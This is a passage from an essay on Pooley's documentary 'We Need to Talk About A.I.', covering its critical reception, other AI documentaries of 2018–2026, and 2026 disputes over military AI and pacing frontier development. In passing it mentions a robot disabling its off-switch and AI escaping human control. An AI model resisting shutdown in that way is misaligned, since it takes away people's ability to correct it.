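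The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues instead that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not act out of fear or revenge. Improvements in image recognition since 2012 have strengthened his case, but recognising a rifle is much easier than working out what the person holding it intends.

Cameron has become more worried since the film. In late 2025 he told an Australian television programme that an AI arms race involving nuclear command was no longer science fiction, according to Ferguson and Freri in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*. He also complained about "a bunch of rich people trying to get richer" by being first to superintelligence. GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* reports his argument that modern warfare leaves so little time for decisions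 that only a superintelligence might be able to keep up. If he is right, keeping a person in charge of each strike would put an army at a disadvantage, and the pressure to drop that safeguard would grow as weapons became faster. Cameron does not oppose AI altogether, and in 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators.

### The control question in 2026

Pooley's interviewees worried about corporate and military control of AI, but in 2026 a company and a military fought over how AI could be used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the US government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a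 federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

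Anthropic put government business at risk, so greed does not explain its position very well. But its limits would protect the public only as long as its managers chose to keep them. The government can reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the country defends itself. That argument is serious for weapons but weaker for surveillance, where people may need protection from the government itself.

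AI companies have also begun asking for help in slowing the race. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

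Both sides could be partly right, because common rules would let every company be more careful without falling behind but could also make it harder for smaller companies to compete. American legislation would do little about the race with China. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026) that Trump would accept guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind.

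## Reception and place among documentaries about AI

Critics largely ignored Pooley's film. Only three reviews are easy to find, all from around the time of its release: Greg Wheeler's in The Review Geek, Jeffrey Sanzel's for TBR News Media and Catriona Campbell's on her own website. None appeared in a national newspaper or a major film magazine. In early 2026 Rotten Tomatoes still had no reviews of the film.

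### What the reviewers thought

Wheeler gave the film 6.5 out of 10 in The Review Geek. He called it balanced and thought it worked best when the experts contradicted one another. He mainly criticised Dullea's narration, which he found "almost parodical" and blamed for sensationalising the subject. He thought the Fox News clips made this worse, although reports from other countries partly made up for them. He also wanted more on BabyX and on merging with machines, and he finished the film interested but unsatisfied.

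Sanzel was more generous. He called the film "occasionally alarmist" and wrote that it raises far more questions than it tries to answer, but he assumed that Pooley intended this and recommended it as "a great place to start". He heard "dry menace" in the narration, which Wheeler had found close to parody. Campbell thought the mixture of interviews, graphics and archive footage created urgency without "going totally doomster on us". Her verdict comes from a short extract on NZ On Screen, which also quotes Wheeler's praise but none of his complaints, so she may have had reservations too.

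The three disagree mostly about tone. Wheeler blames the narration and the news clips for the alarm, and Sanzel calls the montage of demagogues unsubtle, but neither accuses the experts of exaggerating. Whether viewers find the film alarmist will probably depend on how seriously they take Dullea. Wheeler's complaint about depth is stronger, because Sanzel lists about a dozen questions that the film raises, from whether machines can feel to whether they can have rights, and 86 minutes is too short to treat so many properly.

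Viewers' ratings and reviews add little evidence about the film's reception, because people who rate or review an obscure documentary are unlikely to be typical of those who saw it. The film has 3.5 out of 5 on the streaming site Brew, from only 45 ratings. The featured viewer review on IMDb is by a self-described "amateur futurist" who says every thinking person should have to watch the film.

The film seems to have won no awards. The New Zealand Film Commission lists none for it, though it lists a festival selection and a prize for *The Girl on the Bridge*, Pooley's other 2020 film. There is also little evidence that teachers have used the film, though one online list of AI resources includes it alongside better-known documentaries.

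Skipping festivals must have lost Pooley some reviews, though perhaps not many, since before ChatGPT a documentary about AI could play at many festivals and still get few reviews. *iHuman*, the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary about the AI industry, premiered at Amsterdam's documentary festival in November 2019. Its sales agent, Cinephil, quotes a Variety report that more than 700 people came to a 10 a.m. Sunday screening, and lists over a dozen later festivals. Even so, the film's Rotten Tomatoes page has only five critics' reviews. One was in the Guardian, whose critic gave it three stars out of five and praised the range and calibre of the interviews.

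### Other AI documentaries of the time

At least three other feature documentaries about AI appeared between 2018 and 2020. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) is the closest in subject to Pooley's. *Machine*, which was on release in New Zealand in June 2020, is more reassuring, and Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* (2020) is about harm that software was already causing.

Paine's best-known interviewee is Elon Musk, who also paid for a weekend of free streaming. Pooley shares four interviewees with *iHuman*: Russell, Tegmark, Schmidhuber and Kosinski. Hessen Schei, who directed *iHuman*, also filmed Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and a researcher who had resigned from Google over its plans for a censored search engine in China. So at least one prominent person from the companies missing from Pooley's film was willing to appear in a documentary about AI.

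Kantayya's *Coded Bias* instead follows Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who studies errors in facial recognition, and most of its other experts are women too. In Independent Lens' *“Coded Bias” Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kantayya says that audiences asked about the mostly female cast at every public screening. Her explanation is that people who have been on the margins of society can see the technology from the position of "those for whom it could fail". Pooley's mostly male cast may likewise have influenced which harms she covered.

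The harm that most moved Kantayya was small by the standards of Pooley's film. Police stopped and searched a 14-year-old in school uniform because facial recognition had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Hessen Schei covers surveillance on a much larger scale, including China's use of cameras, checkpoints and predictive policing against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. She also covers Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to target voters. Neither reviewer mentions comparable material in Pooley's film. In Sanzel's account, Facebook's suicide-risk software is simply an example of what AI can now do, whereas Hessen Schei treats monitoring Facebook users as a danger in itself.

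*iHuman* also covers superintelligence. In the film's transcript, which accompanies Piroddi's essay *The Digital Conundrum*, Sutskever uses animals in the path of a new highway to make much the same point that Harris made with ants. He also warns that a race to build AGI leaves less time for safety. He makes this argument in only a few sentences, so Pooley could have found room for it.

Paine tried to cover both the danger of machines that surpass people and that of companies that abuse personal data. FlickFilosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* criticized him for conflating the two and for leaving out people already working on solutions. Musk warns in the film that "we have five years", which the reviewer took to mean the time left before AI exceeds human abilities and escapes control. Neither had happened when the five years ended in 2023. *Coded Bias* has aged better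 because its argument does not depend on a date.

Like Pooley's film, the documentary *Machine* features scientists, philosophers and business people, who do not always agree. RNZ's *Machine* (2020) describes the film as an attempt to reassure viewers that robots will not hunt them down, and reports one expert's opinion that robots are mostly good at cleaning floors. The film still covers pilotless bombers and the fear of job loss. RNZ sums up its advice as using human intelligence when developing the artificial kind, which is uncontroversial but hard to act on.

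In *iHuman*, Hessen Schei asks for something more definite. The British Council synopsis refers to a need for international standards and regulation, and several interviewees support this. Schmidhuber disagrees, saying that regulation will fail because scientists are too curious to obey it and armed forces too afraid of falling behind. The film nevertheless ends with almost the same question as Pooley's: "What do we want the role of humans to be in this world?" Tegmark appears in both films and may have supplied both lines. In *iHuman*, the question follows a call for international rules, which at least gives viewers a policy to support. Sanzel mentions nothing so specific in Pooley's film.

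### The films of 2026

In *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*, a column for Documentary magazine, anlen and Cizek (2026) reported that every major festival so far that year had shown at least one documentary made with or about AI. Two of these films premiered at Sundance in January.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, repeats Pooley's format of opposing experts on a much larger scale. Roher, who is about to become a father, wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. According to Muldowney and Bender's *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026), he begins by interviewing "doomers", who expect a catastrophe, and turns to "boosters", who expect enormous benefits, after his wife asks him to find some hope. He then looks for people who can help him choose between the two views, and ends with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic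 and Google DeepMind.

None of the main interviewees in Roher's film had appeared in Pooley's. Her experts were mostly professors and researchers, while Roher gives the last word to chief executives. Pooley's questioner is unseen, but Roher conducts his interviews on camera, so viewers could see him press people for an answer. Several critics thought he did not press them enough. One of them, in Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026), wanted him to ask the company heads why anybody needed the technology at all.

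Focus Features opened the film in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, where it grossed about US$1.3 million. In June, Rotten Tomatoes rated 89 per cent of 53 critics' reviews as positive and gave an audience score of 87 per cent from more than 100 verified ratings. By October, the critics' figure was 86 per cent of 57 reviews. Metacritic's score was 65 out of 100, from ten critics. Rotten Tomatoes reports the share of reviews that are positive, while Metacritic averages critics' scores, so the gap suggests that many reviews were mildly favourable.

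*The AI Doc* reached Netflix by September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) puts the film's potential audience at hundreds of millions of people. The centre, a campaign group whose three co-founders appear in the film, asks viewers to share it with five people and host a screening. Its campaign page offers a discussion guide, a list of policies and a movement to join. Pooley's film had no comparable campaign.

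Critics disagreed about whether such activity could achieve anything. Film Festival Today welcomed the call to action, but F This Movie! (2026) concluded that viewers could do nothing to stop AI and would learn nothing new about it. Tristan Harris, one of the centre's founders, told Democracy Now! in October that the race between companies and countries will change when competitors fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. If he is right, frightening a large audience could be useful in itself. Roher said in the same interview that he was "really scared".

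Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, the other Sundance film, rejects the dispute about superintelligence. Veatch told Documentary magazine that it is "a lie" that computers can think and will replace humanity. She made the film without funding and attributes the lack of it partly to the film's message. According to Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary*, she interviewed more than 40 experts and traced AI to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who ranked people by race, class and supposed fitness. The harms she lists are current ones, including water use, pollution, plagiarism and fake nude images (Adams, 2026, *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*).

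Computer Weekly's *Challenging AI hype narratives with director Valerie Veatch* says that boosters and doomers tell much the same story, in which AI has a will of its own and nobody can prevent its arrival. Veatch wants people to refuse the technology instead. Carrier called her film a "great starter pack" in *Ghost In The Machine asks the big questions of our time*. Her history of the field may explain much about why the industry values intelligence as it does, but it cannot settle what machines will be able to do, because a field with ugly origins can still produce machines that outperform people.

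Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which opened at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June, is a history told by people who built the technology, including Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* (2026) describes the film as ominous and says the creators of AI are scarier than the AI. Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* quotes Hinton on whether humanity is doomed. He thinks "people are toast" when he is slightly depressed, but that they will find a way when he is cheerful. In *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, Pooley conveys the same uncertainty by cutting between two people who each sound sure.

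There is no sign that Pooley's film influenced any of these films. Roher says in his film that the project began when he tried an image generator and found it impressive and terrifying. Veatch's began when OpenAI invited her to test its video generator, Sora, whose racist and sexist output horrified her. Universal handled Pooley's film in some countries and *The AI Doc* outside the United States, but a shared distributor is not evidence that Roher drew on Pooley's film.

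### Which criticisms also fit Pooley's film

The column by anlen and Cizek lists nine warning signs that a documentary reinforces the AI industry's myths. It names no films, though the first-time father it describes, musing about human and artificial intelligence, sounds very much like Roher. Pooley's film avoids most of the signs. It has no chatbot-written script, no simulated wisdom from a dead celebrity and no reality-TV game about saving the world.

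Two of the signs fit, at least partly. One is a cast of mostly white men who know each other, each introduced as an "AI expert". Pooley's cast is mostly men, and the film's publicity was loose about expertise, although IMDb's credits suggest that the film itself labels people more carefully. The other sign is ending on the question "What makes us human?" Pooley ends by asking what role people want humans to have, which is a little better because it implies that they can choose.

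Muldowney and Bender make more substantial objections to *The AI Doc*. Bender, a linguist, was interviewed for both Sundance films and felt misled about the purpose of Roher's. She is therefore not a neutral judge, but her examples are specific. One speaker says without challenge that AI can generate images "from scratch", although image generators depend on huge collections of existing pictures. Pooley's method gives some protection against such errors because another expert may contradict the first, but it does not replace fact-checking, since viewers who hear both still do not know who is right.

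They also accuse Roher of confusing existing products with imagined machines. Pooley's film seems open to the same charge. It moves from robot surgery and chess to AGI, and Wheeler came away presuming that AGI was the "next natural extension" of today's AI. Brooks, whom Pooley interviewed for the film, has spent years disputing that idea.

The complaint about doomers and boosters applies less to Pooley's film. In Roher's film, the two opposing camps mostly agree that extremely powerful AI is coming and argue about whether it will be good. Pooley includes people who doubt that it is coming, such as Brooks and Booch, and sets them directly against those who are worried. In Roher's film, that doubt comes mainly from a few critics such as Bender.

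### The case for opposed experts

TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) dismissed Roher's film in its headline as an "unproductive both-sides documentary". But experts do disagree about AI, and hiding this disagreement misleads the audience as much as exaggerating it. Brian Tallerico defended Roher's uncertain ending on these grounds in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. He thought AI's promise and dangers were both already visible, and that people could improve the odds of a good result only by talking about all of it.

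The form also suits beginners. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* calls *The AI Doc* sentimental but a perfect introduction for lay viewers, much as Sanzel had said of Pooley's film. fitzyhistory's *The AI:Doc Should Be Required Viewing in Schools* argues for showing it to students. A classroom may be the best place for this kind of film, because a teacher can pause it and ask why two experts disagree.

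Both films include so many people that they leave little time for them to explain their views. Roher has more than 25 interviewees in 104 minutes, so each gets about as little time as Pooley's do. With six interviewees instead of 22, Pooley could have given each up to 14 minutes, enough for Russell to explain why a robot might disable its off-switch and for Brooks to say why he expects people to notice the problem long before that happens.
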